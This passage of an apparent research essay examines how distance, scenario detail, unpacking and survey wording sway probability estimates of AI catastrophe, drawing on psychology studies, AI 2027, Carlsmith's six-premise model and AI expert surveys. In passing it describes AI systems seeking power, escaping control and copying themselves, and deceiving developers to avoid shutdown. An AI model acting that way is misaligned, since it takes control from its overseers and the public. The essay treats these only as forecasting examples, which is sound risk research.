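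Hanson's point about overconfidence depends least on the theory. He cites the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to overestimate how well they can explain mechanical and natural processes. The illusion doesn't require distance, since people can overestimate how well they can explain a lock they are holding. Someone who has never tried to explain how an AI system would cause a catastrophe, or how engineers would prevent one, may be overconfident for the same reason, whether the question is about 2030 or 2100.

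It is also unclear whether the effect Hanson describes would raise or lower a probability estimate. He thinks that people considering the distant future dwell too much on unlikely global events, which would suggest that they overestimate the chance of catastrophe. But Wakslak and Trope's finding implies that the same abstract thinking lowers the estimate. Overconfidence could make a person too sure of catastrophe or too sure of safety, depending on which simple theory she started with. So even a reader who accepts all of construal level theory can't use it to tell whether survey answers are too high or too low.

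### Concern and action on climate change

Climate change is the best-studied case of a risk that campaigners have tried to make feel closer. Van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023), in *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated*, reviewed the research and found little evidence for the usual argument that people fail to act because they see climate change as distant in place and time. In opinion polls, most people see it as happening now and close by. Those who see it as more distant are not necessarily less willing to act.

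Their review is a reason not to infer how distant a risk feels from its date or location. Researchers who study AI catastrophe could make this mistake by assuming that the public finds it remote because a question mentions the year 2100.

In *“Proximising” climate change reconsidered*, Brügger and colleagues tested the usual strategy of making climate change feel closer. They argue that construal level theory predicts a change in what people base their decisions on when a risk comes closer, not an increase in action. In two experiments, people led to focus on nearby climate change relied more on fear when they judged the risk and decided what to support, while people led to focus on distant climate change relied more on their scepticism. Bringing the risk closer could therefore increase support mainly among people who are frightened.

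The evidence that fear matters more at close range is mixed. Brügger and colleagues found this pattern when they used the fear that participants reported, but not when they induced fear experimentally. People who say they are afraid of climate change differ from others in many ways, including their politics and how much they know about it, and any of these differences could explain the pattern. The experimental result is better evidence because the researchers controlled who received the fear induction.

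It is also hard to change how distant climate change feels. Langlais, Mauduy and colleagues (2024), in *‘Going the distance’?*, note that experiments often fail to reduce the felt distance much and that people's responses don't change consistently. If a message about local flooding neither makes climate change feel closer nor increases support, we learn little about how feeling closer would have affected support.

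*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* reports the largest test, of 11 interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. The sample is large enough to make small effects credible. Reducing psychological distance strengthened belief in climate change the most, but only by 2.3%. Writing a letter to a member of a future generation increased policy support the most (2.6%), and provoking negative emotions increased willingness to share information the most (12.1%). None of the interventions got people to do more of an effortful tree-planting task.

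Experiments on other messages show a similar pattern. Wang, Thier and colleagues (2023), in *Persuasive effects of temporal framing in health messaging*, found that messages about the present changed people's intentions more than messages about the future, with no significant difference in attitudes or behaviour. Huang and Xu also found a small effect on intentions and none on attitudes. Stating an intention in a questionnaire takes little effort, so intentions are the weakest evidence of the three that people will act.

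### The As-If Machine experiments

Ashkinaze and colleagues ran two experiments that were much more successful at making a risk feel close. Their system, the As-If Machine, asks participants about their circumstances and uses the answers to write the opening of a story in which an event affects their lives. Participants continue the story for six or seven minutes, and the AI suggests short continuations that they can accept or ignore.

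The first experiment, with 1,007 Americans, was about cuts to science funding. The second, with 894 people, was about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted daily life. Ashkinaze and colleagues randomly assigned participants to write a story about the subject, to read an expert-written vignette about it, or to use the system to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity. In the science funding story, the participant needed a specialist doctor and faced a 14-month wait because the government had cut training grants. The vignette was about a girl cured of cancer by a new treatment.

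| Effect of co-writing, in standard deviations | Science funding | Satellite cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, compared with the vignette | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Closeness, compared with irrelevant writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Attitudes, compared with the vignette | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Attitudes, compared with irrelevant writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

Closeness rose by nearly the same amount in both experiments, but relative to the vignette, attitudes moved more than three times as much for satellites as for science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues think this is because people had firmer opinions about science funding. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellites in the previous two years, and political ideology explained more of people's views on it. In the science funding experiment, co-writing also had almost no effect on the attitudes of people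 who already knew the subject fairly well.

This explanation is plausible, but the two experiments also measured attitudes differently. In the science funding experiment, participants rated how much American science had benefited them and chose what share of federal spending should go to health research. In the satellite experiment, they answered seven questions about importance, spending and how they would vote. Ashkinaze and colleagues changed the questions partly because answers to the original two had moved so little, so some of the gap may come from better measures in the second experiment.

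They then used mediation analysis to examine whether closeness caused the change in attitudes. They estimated how much the intervention raised closeness and how strongly closeness predicted attitudes among people who had the same intervention, then multiplied the two. The product, called the indirect effect, was 0.24 standard deviations for satellites compared with the vignette, a little under half of the total effect of 0.54.

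The researchers randomised the writing task but not closeness. They can be confident that co-writing raised both closeness and support, but the link between the two is only a correlation. A participant who realised while writing that her bank card depends on satellites might have come to feel that an attack was relevant to her and, separately, to favour spending more on security. Participants could also have felt the subject was more relevant because they had been persuaded, rather than the other way round. They answered both sets of questions in the same sitting, so the researchers can't tell which changed first. The questions also overlap, since someone who agrees that satellite cybersecurity is relevant to her life will naturally rate it as personally important.

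Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis does not establish causation. They also checked how strong a hidden common cause would have to be to explain away the indirect effect. It would need to produce a correlation of about 0.40 between the unexplained parts of closeness and attitudes in the first experiment, and of 0.56 or more in the second. Both thresholds are fairly high, especially for satellites. But the check covers only hidden common causes, so it does not rule out the possibility that attitudes were influencing closeness.

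An indirect effect can be misleading, as one of the results for science funding shows. Compared with irrelevant writing, co-writing had an estimated indirect effect of 0.33 through closeness, but its total effect on attitudes was only 0.10. If both figures are right, co-writing must also have reduced support by 0.23 in some other way. That is possible, since some participants said they had become absorbed in their own predicament and thought less about funding as a policy. But the analysis is at least as likely to have exaggerated the effect of closeness. A better test would raise closeness in several unrelated ways and see whether attitudes changed each time.

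The closeness and attitude questions did not ask how likely the events were. Participants' comments suggest that likelihood would have been worth measuring separately. In the satellite experiment, the most common criticism was that the story was implausible, and one participant called it "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Yet attitudes moved most in this experiment. People may have become more willing to spend money on preventing an attack without thinking it more likely, which would be reasonable if they had just learned how much damage it could do.

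### Closeness, abstraction and accuracy

These experiments changed how close a risk felt, but they don't show that people began to think less abstractly in the sense that construal level theory intends. One of the four closeness questions about satellites asked whether an attack felt abstract or concrete. Answers to it reflect how vivid the event seemed, and a person could call an attack concrete while still describing it by its purpose and general features. Calderon and colleagues' replication gives the clearest evidence that feelings of distance can change without much change in abstract thinking, since its near and far versions felt very different but people thought hardly any more abstractly about the far ones.

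Neither change necessarily makes a probability more accurate. Lermer and colleagues could check this against official death statistics for Germany, where the annual risk of dying from a concussion, for example, is about 1 in a million. The students in their first experiment generally overestimated very rare causes of death and underestimated common ones. Thinking concretely raised both kinds of estimate, which made the answers more accurate for common causes and less accurate for rare ones. Risk managers who did no word task were already right about nearly all the rare causes, but the concrete task led others to overestimate them.

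Raising people's estimates therefore helps only if they were too low to begin with, and there are no statistics on AI catastrophe to check them against. If the office worker spent seven minutes writing about an AI disaster in her own street, it would probably feel closer to her, and she might learn how much of her life depends on a few computer systems, but she would have no new evidence about how probable the disaster was.

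## How detail in a scenario changes its judged probability

The office worker's story about her street would be full of details, and each added detail can lower the story's probability or leave it the same, but can never raise it. For example, "the power will fail next winter because of an AI system" cannot be more probable than "the power will fail next winter", because the first can't happen without the second.

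A scenario's probability can fall quickly as steps are added, even when each step is likely. Suppose a path to catastrophe has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With ten such steps, it is about 11%.

People can judge a well-told story more probable than its ending alone, and a list of ways something could happen more probable than a single phrase that covers them all. Both judgments are mistakes, because an event is at least as probable as any more specific version of it. When people instead estimate the probability of each step and multiply, their answer may be too low.

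### The conjunction fallacy

In 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported an experiment on 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that, in the same year, the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The forecasters also answered a question about oil, and students in Canada answered one about a flood.

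| Outcome | Estimate for the outcome alone | Added cause | Estimate for both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet diplomatic break (forecasters) | 0.14% | Soviet invasion of Poland | 0.47% |
| 30% fall in US oil consumption (forecasters) | 0.22% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.36% |
| North American flood that drowns over 1,000 people (students) | 2.2% | Earthquake in California | 3.1% |

The figures are geometric means, so a few very high answers affect them less than they would affect ordinary means. Adding the invasion more than tripled the estimate, although an extra condition cannot make an event more likely. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

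None of these forecasters contradicted themselves, however, because each saw only one version of the question. The mention of Poland may also have alerted the second group to an important cause that the first group had missed. Someone who realises that a crisis in Poland could end diplomatic relations has good reason to think a break more probable. In that case, the mistake could lie mainly in the lower estimate. Neither event happened in 1983, but we can learn almost nothing from that about whether 0.14% or 0.47% was the better forecast.

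A question about health avoids this problem because people saw both options. Tversky and Kahneman described a man chosen at random from a survey and asked 115 students whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. 58% wrongly chose the second option. When the question instead combined one man's heart attack with an unrelated man's age, only 29% of another group made the equivalent mistake. The connection between age and heart attacks therefore seems to have caused much of the error.

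Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how probable an effect is given its cause than how probable it is that both occur. People know this isn't quite what the question asks, but the higher figure still raises their answer. A reader of an AI scenario could make the same mistake. She might think that an AI system that had escaped human control and copied itself around the world would probably cause a catastrophe, and so overestimate the probability of the entire sequence, including the escape.

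Adding a motive can also make an event seem more likely. In another experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked students to rank the possible results of a police investigation into a businessman by how likely they were. Half of the students given the possibility that he had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police" ranked it above his being a drug addict, compared with only 23% of those given the same possibility without the motive. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive has this effect when it is plausible but doesn't come to mind by itself. Saying that an AI system deceived its developers to avoid being switched off might likewise make the deception seem more likely, at least to readers who hadn't thought of that motive.

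### Support theory and unpacking

A description can become more detailed and still cover the same events. "A flood caused by an earthquake" is a smaller category than "a flood", but "a flood caused by an earthquake, a hurricane, a burst dam or anything else" covers the same events as "a flood". Replacing a general description with a list like this is called unpacking. Unpacking often changes how probable people judge an event to be, although it shouldn't.

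Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed an explanation. They argue that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. When exactly one of two descriptions must be true, the judged probability of A rather than B is

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

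where s(A) is the support for A and s(B) is the support for B. The second part of the theory is that an unpacked description usually has at least as much support as the general one. A list may remind people of possibilities they had overlooked, or make them give more weight to ones they already knew.

The table below applies the formula to an AI catastrophe with invented support values, and assumes that unpacking either side doubles its support.

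| Wording of the question | Support for catastrophe | Support for no catastrophe | Judged chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side unpacked | 2 | 18 | 10% |
| Catastrophe unpacked into loss of control, engineered pandemics, war and other routes | 4 | 18 | 18% |
| No catastrophe unpacked into effective safeguards, slow progress, a government ban and other routes | 2 | 36 | 5% |

A researcher could therefore move the answer from 5% to 18% without changing the event or giving anyone new facts. If the list included a route the respondent had forgotten, her new answer might also be more accurate.

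In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half estimated the chances of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half saw the same list with three more diagnoses, including appendicitis, added before "none of the above". Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" an average of 50%, while those with the longer list gave the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" a total of 69%. The average estimate for gastroenteritis was 31% with the short list and 16% with the longer one, although the patient's symptoms were the same.

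Forgetting may partly explain this result, since a busy doctor might not think of appendicitis. A second experiment makes it less likely to be the whole explanation, because it used outcomes that physicians could hardly forget, such as a patient living another five years. Redelmeier and colleagues told 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv about a man who had just had a heart attack, and asked each of them to estimate the probability of one of four outcomes, assigned at random. The average estimates were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for surviving that stay but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living longer than ten years. These outcomes cover every possibility and don't overlap, so the estimates should add up to 100%, but they added up to 164%.

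Yes-or-no questions seem to produce more consistent estimates. When the researchers asked one group of medical students how likely the same man was to survive his hospital stay and another how likely he was to die during it, the average answers were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. By analogy, estimates of the chance of human extinction and the chance of human survival should also add up to about 100%. But if surveys ask different people about extinction from AI, from pandemics and from nuclear war, adding up their answers may greatly exaggerate the total chance of extinction.

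New evidence can make this inflation worse. In *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997) told 115 people that a student was definitely studying one of four social sciences, named a course the student had taken, and asked for the probability of each subject. All but seven people gave probabilities that summed to more than 100%. The total was higher for courses such as statistics, which fit all four subjects fairly well, than for courses such as modern physics, which fit none of them. Evidence that fits every option should leave the total at 100%, but people raised their estimates for each subject without lowering the others enough.

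News about AI may often be of this kind. A report that a new model is much better at breaking into computers makes an AI takeover, a terrorist attack and a war between states all easier to imagine. Someone who estimates the probability of each separately may raise all three estimates without noticing that these are partly alternative ways for the same disaster to happen.

### Lists that lower estimates

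Unpacking an event into examples can also lower its judged probability. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, varied whether the listed examples were typical of their category. Typical examples made no difference, but atypical ones lowered the estimates. Support theory as it then stood couldn't explain the decrease.

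People judged death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" less probable than death from "a disease". Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai, in *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, explain that people may think of the listed examples instead of those that would otherwise come to mind, such as cancer and heart disease. Unusual examples can still raise an estimate if the evidence for them seems stronger than the evidence for the examples they replace.

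Their own four experiments, with 1,115 people in total, found that the variety of the examples also affects the judged probability. People gave a higher probability that an Italian businessman would visit "Warsaw, Marseilles, Helsinki or some other European city" than that he would visit "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city". The first list may have reminded them of more parts of Europe. Some people may instead have taken the second question to be only about Eastern Europe, in which case a lower answer would be correct.

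*Unpacking Unpacking* (Redden and Frederick, 2011) gives a third reason why unpacking can fail. In its six studies, more detail often made an event seem less likely, especially when people could already think of the details easily. A longer description is harder to take in, and people treated this difficulty as a sign that the event was improbable.

Unpacking can lower estimates, but the abstract of *From Confidence to Spillover Effects* (2026) still describes the upward effect as robust, and reports that unpacking raised people's estimates of carbon dioxide emissions from travel. The direction depends on the list and on what the reader already knows. A survey that illustrated AI catastrophe with three obscure industrial accidents might get lower estimates than one that gave no examples. A detailed list of familiar risks might raise the estimates of people who are new to the subject and lower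 those of specialists, who already know the risks.

### Tetlock's scenario exercises

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested a method that consultants sell to businesses as a cure for overconfidence. Clients imagine a wide range of futures and write a full story about how each could come about. He had political experts do this for the possible break-up of Canada and for the Japanese economy. The economist Bryan Caplan summarised the results on Econlib (2006).

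Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities added up to about 100%. Afterwards, they judged every outcome more probable, and their totals for Canada averaged 158%. Their forecasts became less accurate because they raised their estimates for events that didn't happen.

Tetlock's explanation is that vivid, plausible stories make it hard to keep the other possibilities in mind. An expert who has just imagined Quebec leaving Canada and Alberta moving closer to the United States judges that future more probable. She then raises her estimate for the next future she imagines without lowering the first estimate enough.

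The total of 158% is stronger evidence of a mistake than the result about Poland, because the possibilities can't all have been as probable as these experts judged. The loss of accuracy is less conclusive because Canada stayed together, so anything that made a break-up seem more probable would look bad in hindsight. If Quebec had left, the same exercise might have appeared to improve forecasts of that event, even though the total would still have been impossible.

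The people most affected were specialists in the subject who were also "foxes", Tetlock's term for open-minded thinkers who draw on many ideas. "Hedgehogs", who rely on one big theory, tended to dismiss strange scenarios and so avoided the error. Similarly, Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, found that professional observers of world politics with strong theoretical commitments were more likely to reject suggestions that history had nearly turned out differently. The foxes' susceptibility was an exception to Tetlock's general finding that they forecast better than hedgehogs. It suggests that knowledge and open-mindedness won't necessarily protect an AI expert from being swayed by a series of detailed scenarios, and might even make her more susceptible.

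### AI 2027 as a detailed scenario

The best-known detailed scenario about AI is AI 2027, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company whose AI systems gradually take over its research, while China steals one of its models and tries to catch up. In one of the story's two endings, AI exterminates humanity, and in the other, people slow down and keep control.

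The co-authors presented the scenario as their best guess about what might happen, but a detailed best guess can still be very improbable as a whole. If a story has 20 steps and each has a 90% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the full story has only a 12% chance, even if no other story of the same length is more probable. Readers can already compare the chapters on 2025 and 2026 with real events, and any step that has happened no longer reduces the probability of the rest.

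The experiments on floods, diplomacy and Canada suggest that readers may overestimate how likely the path described in AI 2027 is. Each event in the story has a clear cause, and the AI systems and governments have understandable motives. But there doesn't appear to be a published experiment in which one group judged the story and another judged only its outcome, so the claim that its detail makes it seem more probable is inferred from experiments on other subjects.

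A reader who thinks the whole story more probable than human extinction from AI by any path has made a mistake in logic. But suppose she had thought extinction from AI almost impossible because she couldn't imagine how it would happen. If the story shows her a route she can't rule out, she could reasonably raise her estimate for AI catastrophe in general. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledge that scenarios can help to establish that an outcome is feasible, although they warn against using them as the main way to estimate its probability.

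It is uncertain whether the detail in AI 2027 makes readers judge catastrophe more or less probable. One ending makes catastrophe more vivid and the other makes avoiding it more vivid, so support could rise for both outcomes. Readers who finish only the more frightening ending would presumably be affected differently from those who finish both.

### Carlsmith's six steps

Others have estimated the risk by dividing a catastrophe into steps and multiplying their probabilities. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith set out six premises about events before 2070. They concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at powerful tasks such as scientific research or military strategy, that make and carry out plans, and that understand how gaining power would help them. He gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

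| Premise | Probability if the earlier premises are true | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than ones that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
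| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's overall estimate was therefore about 5%. He described it as highly unstable, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. Small increases in the individual probabilities are enough to double the original estimate. If the first five rise by 6 to 11 percentage points each, to 74%, 91%, 46%, 74% and 46%, the product is 10%. Lowering the same five from their original values by the same amounts gives 2.4%. Few people could say with confidence which set of probabilities is right.

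Nate Soares, a researcher who is much more worried about AI, praised the report as clear and well reasoned in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), but thought its 5% estimate was much too low. The dispute is partly about the evidence for individual steps and partly about whether multiplying a chain of steps produces a low probability regardless of the evidence.

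A common objection to multiplying the probabilities of a scenario's steps is that the steps aren't independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI is hard to control. If it is, each of five steps towards catastrophe has a 95% chance of happening. Otherwise, each has a 65% chance. Each step has an 80% chance on average, and multiplying five of these gives 33%. The correct answer is the average of 0.95⁵ and 0.65⁵, which is 44%. It is higher because when the first four steps happen, AI is more likely to be hard to control, so the fifth step has about a 90% chance rather than 80%.

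Carlsmith can multiply his probabilities whether or not the steps are independent, because each one is conditional on the earlier premises. But estimating the fifth premise is psychologically difficult. He has to imagine a world in which AI systems have already sought power and caused a trillion dollars of damage, and set aside how unlikely that world seemed at the start. People who don't fully make this adjustment will give estimates that are too low. However, earlier steps can also make later ones less likely. A trillion-dollar disaster might frighten governments into acting, and Carlsmith discusses such warning shots as a way for humanity to correct the problem.

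The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objects more broadly that anyone can make an event look improbable by dividing it into enough stages, because people are reluctant to say that any stage is nearly certain. He calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone who never gives any stage more than 90% can't give an event with five stages more than 59%, or an event with ten stages more than 35%. Carlsmith included an appendix intended to guard against problems with multi-step arguments.

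His defenders can reply that the stages let a reader who rejects the 5% find the premise she disagrees with, change it and recalculate. If she thinks the first two premises are now certain, for example, she can remove them and multiply the other four to get 9.9%. A single number for the whole risk would give her no premise to revise. The fallacy is also a warning about how people may choose their numbers, so a critic still has to show which of the six is too low and why.

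Other critics object that the chain omits alternative routes to catastrophe. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* describes Carlsmith's model as conjunctive, because all six conditions must hold, and contrasts it with a disjunctive model from Soares, in which any one of several conditions is enough. If three other independent routes each had a 3% chance, the total risk would be about 13% rather than 5%. Tversky and Kahneman identified a related problem with scenarios in general. People tend to judge an outcome that follows a series of likely steps as more likely than an equally probable one that could come about in many unlikely ways. Their example of the second kind is the failure of a careful plan. If an AI catastrophe could also come about in many unlikely ways, the most plausible single scenario will account for only part of the risk.

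Carlsmith says that he is considering one version of the worry among others, and he added a little to his product for routes that didn't fit his premises. Readers who treat his 5% as the total risk from AI are therefore misreading him. Sceptics add that it is easy to claim there are many routes to disaster. Turning that claim into a number requires naming the routes, estimating each of them and accounting for overlaps, and Soares's critics complain that he has argued for a disjunctive view without publishing such a model. Support theory also predicts that listing routes will raise people's estimates.

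The most basic disagreement is over whether safety or catastrophe is the outcome that requires several things to happen. In a chain like Carlsmith's, catastrophe happens only if several things go wrong. Some of his critics think that a good outcome also requires several things to go right: researchers must find a reliable way to control powerful AI, every leading developer must use it, and it must keep working as the systems improve. Someone who gives each of five such requirements an 80% chance and multiplies them will get a 33% chance of safety and a 67% chance of catastrophe. Sceptics answer that this method can overstate the risk, just as a chain like Carlsmith's can understate it, because the requirements may be related and some may be unnecessary.

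The two approaches can be checked against each other. If a person gives 80% to each of five steps needed for catastrophe, and also to each of five steps needed to avoid it, she has given each outcome a 33% chance, but the two chances should add up to 100%. Some of her numbers must be wrong, or some of her steps unnecessary. Nobody seems to have tested experimentally how often AI experts make this mistake, or whether their estimates fall when they multiply steps instead of judging the catastrophe as a whole. Researchers could find out by randomly assigning experts to one method or the other.

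## How dates and the wording of milestones change expert answers

Researchers have already run experiments of this kind on dates. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts began in 2016, randomly assigns AI researchers to different wordings of similar questions. The 2023 edition, by Grace and colleagues, produced the 5% median for extinction and had 2,778 respondents, enough to measure the effects of wording fairly precisely. Changing the format of a question about timing moved the answer by 17 years, and asking about "occupations" instead of "tasks" moved it by 69 years.

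### One belief and two questions

A belief about when something will happen can be drawn as a curve showing the probability that it will have happened by each future year. In a fixed-years question, respondents estimate the probability for a given year, while in a fixed-probabilities question they estimate the year when the curve reaches a given probability.

Suppose the office worker thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will be able to do her job within 20 years. If it can't by then, she would give it another 50% chance over the following 20 years, and so on. Her curve is

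P(within t years) = 1 − 0.5^(t/20).

| Fixed-years question | Her answer | Fixed-probabilities question | Her answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely within 10 years? | 29% | When does the chance reach 10%? | In 3 years |
| How likely within 20 years? | 50% | When does it reach 50%? | In 20 years |
| How likely within 40 years? | 75% | When does it reach 90%? | In 66 years |

All six answers lie on the same curve, so a researcher could work out her belief from either set. She would contradict herself if she told one interviewer that the chance reaches 50% in 20 years and another that it is 30% within 20 years.

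Each respondent saw only one format, so the survey can't show whether any individual would contradict themselves in this way, but we can compare medians. If the median answer to "when does the chance reach 50%?" is 20 years, then half of the group puts the chance within 20 years at 50% or more. The median answer to "how likely within 20 years?" should then also be 50%. Adamczewski (2024) points out this property of medians in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* Means lack it, so differences between the average answers would be harder to interpret.

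### The two formats in the 2023 survey

Grace and colleagues gave each half of the respondents one format throughout. One question was about high-level machine intelligence, which they defined as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another was about the full automation of labour, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Adamczewski gives the median answers before any curve fitting.

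| Question | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |

For tasks, the fixed-years group put the same probability twice as far in the future as the other group did. It gave a 10% chance within 10 years and a 50% chance within 40, compared with 5 and 20 years for the other group. After fitting and averaging the curves, Grace and colleagues got almost the same ratio, with a 50% chance in 34 years from the fixed-years format and 17 from the other. The fixed-years format also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 editions.

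The effect also appeared for nearer and more modest milestones. In Adamczewski's analysis of the retail salesperson job, the median fixed-years respondent gave a 50% chance of automation by 2043. In the other format, about 85% of respondents expected the chance to reach 50% by 2043 or sooner.

It isn't clear why this happens. Respondents may take the dates or probabilities in a question as a hint about what is reasonable. If they are asked for the chance at 10, 20 and 40 years, they may spread their answers from low to middling, whatever the dates are. A survey could test this by giving some people 5, 10 and 20 years instead. Respondents asked when the chance will reach 90% may assume it eventually will, and look for a date that doesn't sound absurd.

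People who thought a milestone would never happen could type "never" in the fixed-probabilities format, and Grace and colleagues recorded this as 100 million years. Entries this large inflate the mean. For a 50% chance of automating all occupations, the mean answer was about 784,000 years, which doesn't reflect any respondent's opinion. The published curves instead average people's probabilities for each year and are not sensitive to the number used for "never".

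### The survey on machine experience

A second survey used the same two formats and found no significant difference between them. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024 when an AI system would have subjective experience, meaning that it could perceive and feel from its own point of view. Each person answered in only one format.

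| Question | AI researchers (median) | Public (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that such a system exists now (2024) | 1% | 5% |
| Chance by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Chance by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Year of a 10% chance | 2030 | 2030 |
| Year of a 50% chance | 2050 | 2050 |
| Year of a 90% chance | 2100 | 2075 |

Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and compared the years in which the curves reached 50%. Chance alone could easily produce the difference they found between formats (p = 0.882).

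However, the test covered only the middle of the curves, and the raw answers differ between the two formats at the far end. Researchers gave a 70% chance by 2100 when asked about fixed years, but named 2100 as the year the chance would reach 90% when asked about fixed probabilities. Members of the public gave a 60% chance by 2100 but named 2075 as the year it would reach 90%. As in the expert survey, the fixed-years answers imply later dates.

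Dreksler and colleagues offer a good reason for at least part of this. Respondents in the fixed-probabilities format could not answer "never". When asked separately, the median member of the public gave a 25% chance that AI systems will never have subjective experience. Someone with that view can't give more than a 75% chance that AI will have it by any date, so any year she names for 90% will be too early.

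The two surveys suggest that the format effect is real but depends on the subject or on the dates offered. The machine experience survey offered the present, 2034 and 2100, a much wider spread than 10, 20 and 40 years. If the dates in a question influence people's answers, the wider spread could explain why the middle of the curve moved less.

### All tasks and all occupations

Grace and colleagues combined the two formats and reported a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at all tasks by 2047, based on 1,714 respondents. For all occupations, the date was 2116, based on 774 other respondents. That gap of 69 years compares with 104 years in 2022 (2060 and 2164) and about 75 years in 2016.

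This is strange because an occupation seems to be made of tasks. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could presumably do every job, so experts should give the same date or an earlier one for occupations.

The exact figure of 69 years should be treated with some caution. The fixed-years group answered only for the next 50 years, and its median chance of automating all occupations by then was only 10%, so its contribution to the 2116 date comes largely from extending fitted curves far beyond the answers. The gap also appears in the raw medians, however. The fixed-probabilities group gave a median of 20 years for a 50% chance of automating all tasks, and 70 years for all occupations. The fixed-years group gave a median chance of 30% for automating all tasks within 20 years, and 2% for all occupations.

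Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason, but they list several possible explanations. The first is that people read the definitions differently. A respondent might think of a task as a short, well-specified piece of work, such as drafting a contract, and think a lawyer's job also includes deciding which contract the client needs. She could then give a later date for occupations without contradicting herself. Adamczewski found that answers about occupations for the years 2080 and 2100 formed two large clusters, one near 0% and the other near 100%. Two common readings of the question would produce roughly this pattern, although a real disagreement about the future could look the same.

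Another difference is that only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents who expected a disaster might therefore have given later dates for occupations, but a rough calculation suggests this is unlikely to be the main cause. Suppose the chance of automating all tasks within 20 years is 30% without disruption. Automating all tasks means automating all occupations, so the chance for occupations must be at least 30% multiplied by the chance of no disruption. For that to be as low as 2%, the typical respondent would have to put the chance of no disruption at about 7% or less, and so think a major disruption to science within 20 years was over 90% likely.

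The people asked about occupations had also just estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate will naturally put the automation of all jobs after it. People asked about "every task" weren't prompted to think of the hardest one. This would be an effect of detail like those in the experiments on unpacking. It might well have made the answers better considered, but it might also have fixed people's attention on one hard case.

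The survey has some evidence against another possible explanation, that people think of occupations as including physical work and of tasks as mostly mental. The jobs that respondents named as among the last to be automated were most often in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77), healthcare (56), management (49) and the arts and media (39). Apart from parts of healthcare, few of these are known for manual labour. Respondents also gave a 50% chance that AI could physically install the wiring in a new house within 17 years, or by about 2040, so doubts about robots' physical skills are unlikely to explain a date of 2116.

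The last possible explanation is that people answered about adoption, meaning when employers would actually replace workers, instead of feasibility. Both definitions included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption", but "full automation of labor" sounds like an actual change in the workforce. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, makes this mistake when it says that the estimate for occupations requires economic deployment as well as capability. If specialists can misread the question when writing a report, researchers hurrying through a survey that took about 16 minutes could easily do so too.

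The physical-work and adoption explanations came from trying out the questions on test respondents, and Grace and colleagues left both out of the October 2025 peer-reviewed version of their paper. Adoption still seems one of the more likely causes, along with the earlier questions about specific jobs. But the two blocks of questions differed in several ways, so the survey can't separate these causes. A new survey could easily do so by giving a random half of the tasks group the same four occupations first, or by dropping the phrase "full automation of labor".

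Grace and colleagues also estimated timing in a third way. They asked people how much of the progress towards human-level performance in their own area had occurred since they started working in it, and projected that rate forward. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years for all tasks and far from the 93 for all occupations. This gives the earlier date some support, though it assumes that the remaining progress will be no harder than the progress already made.

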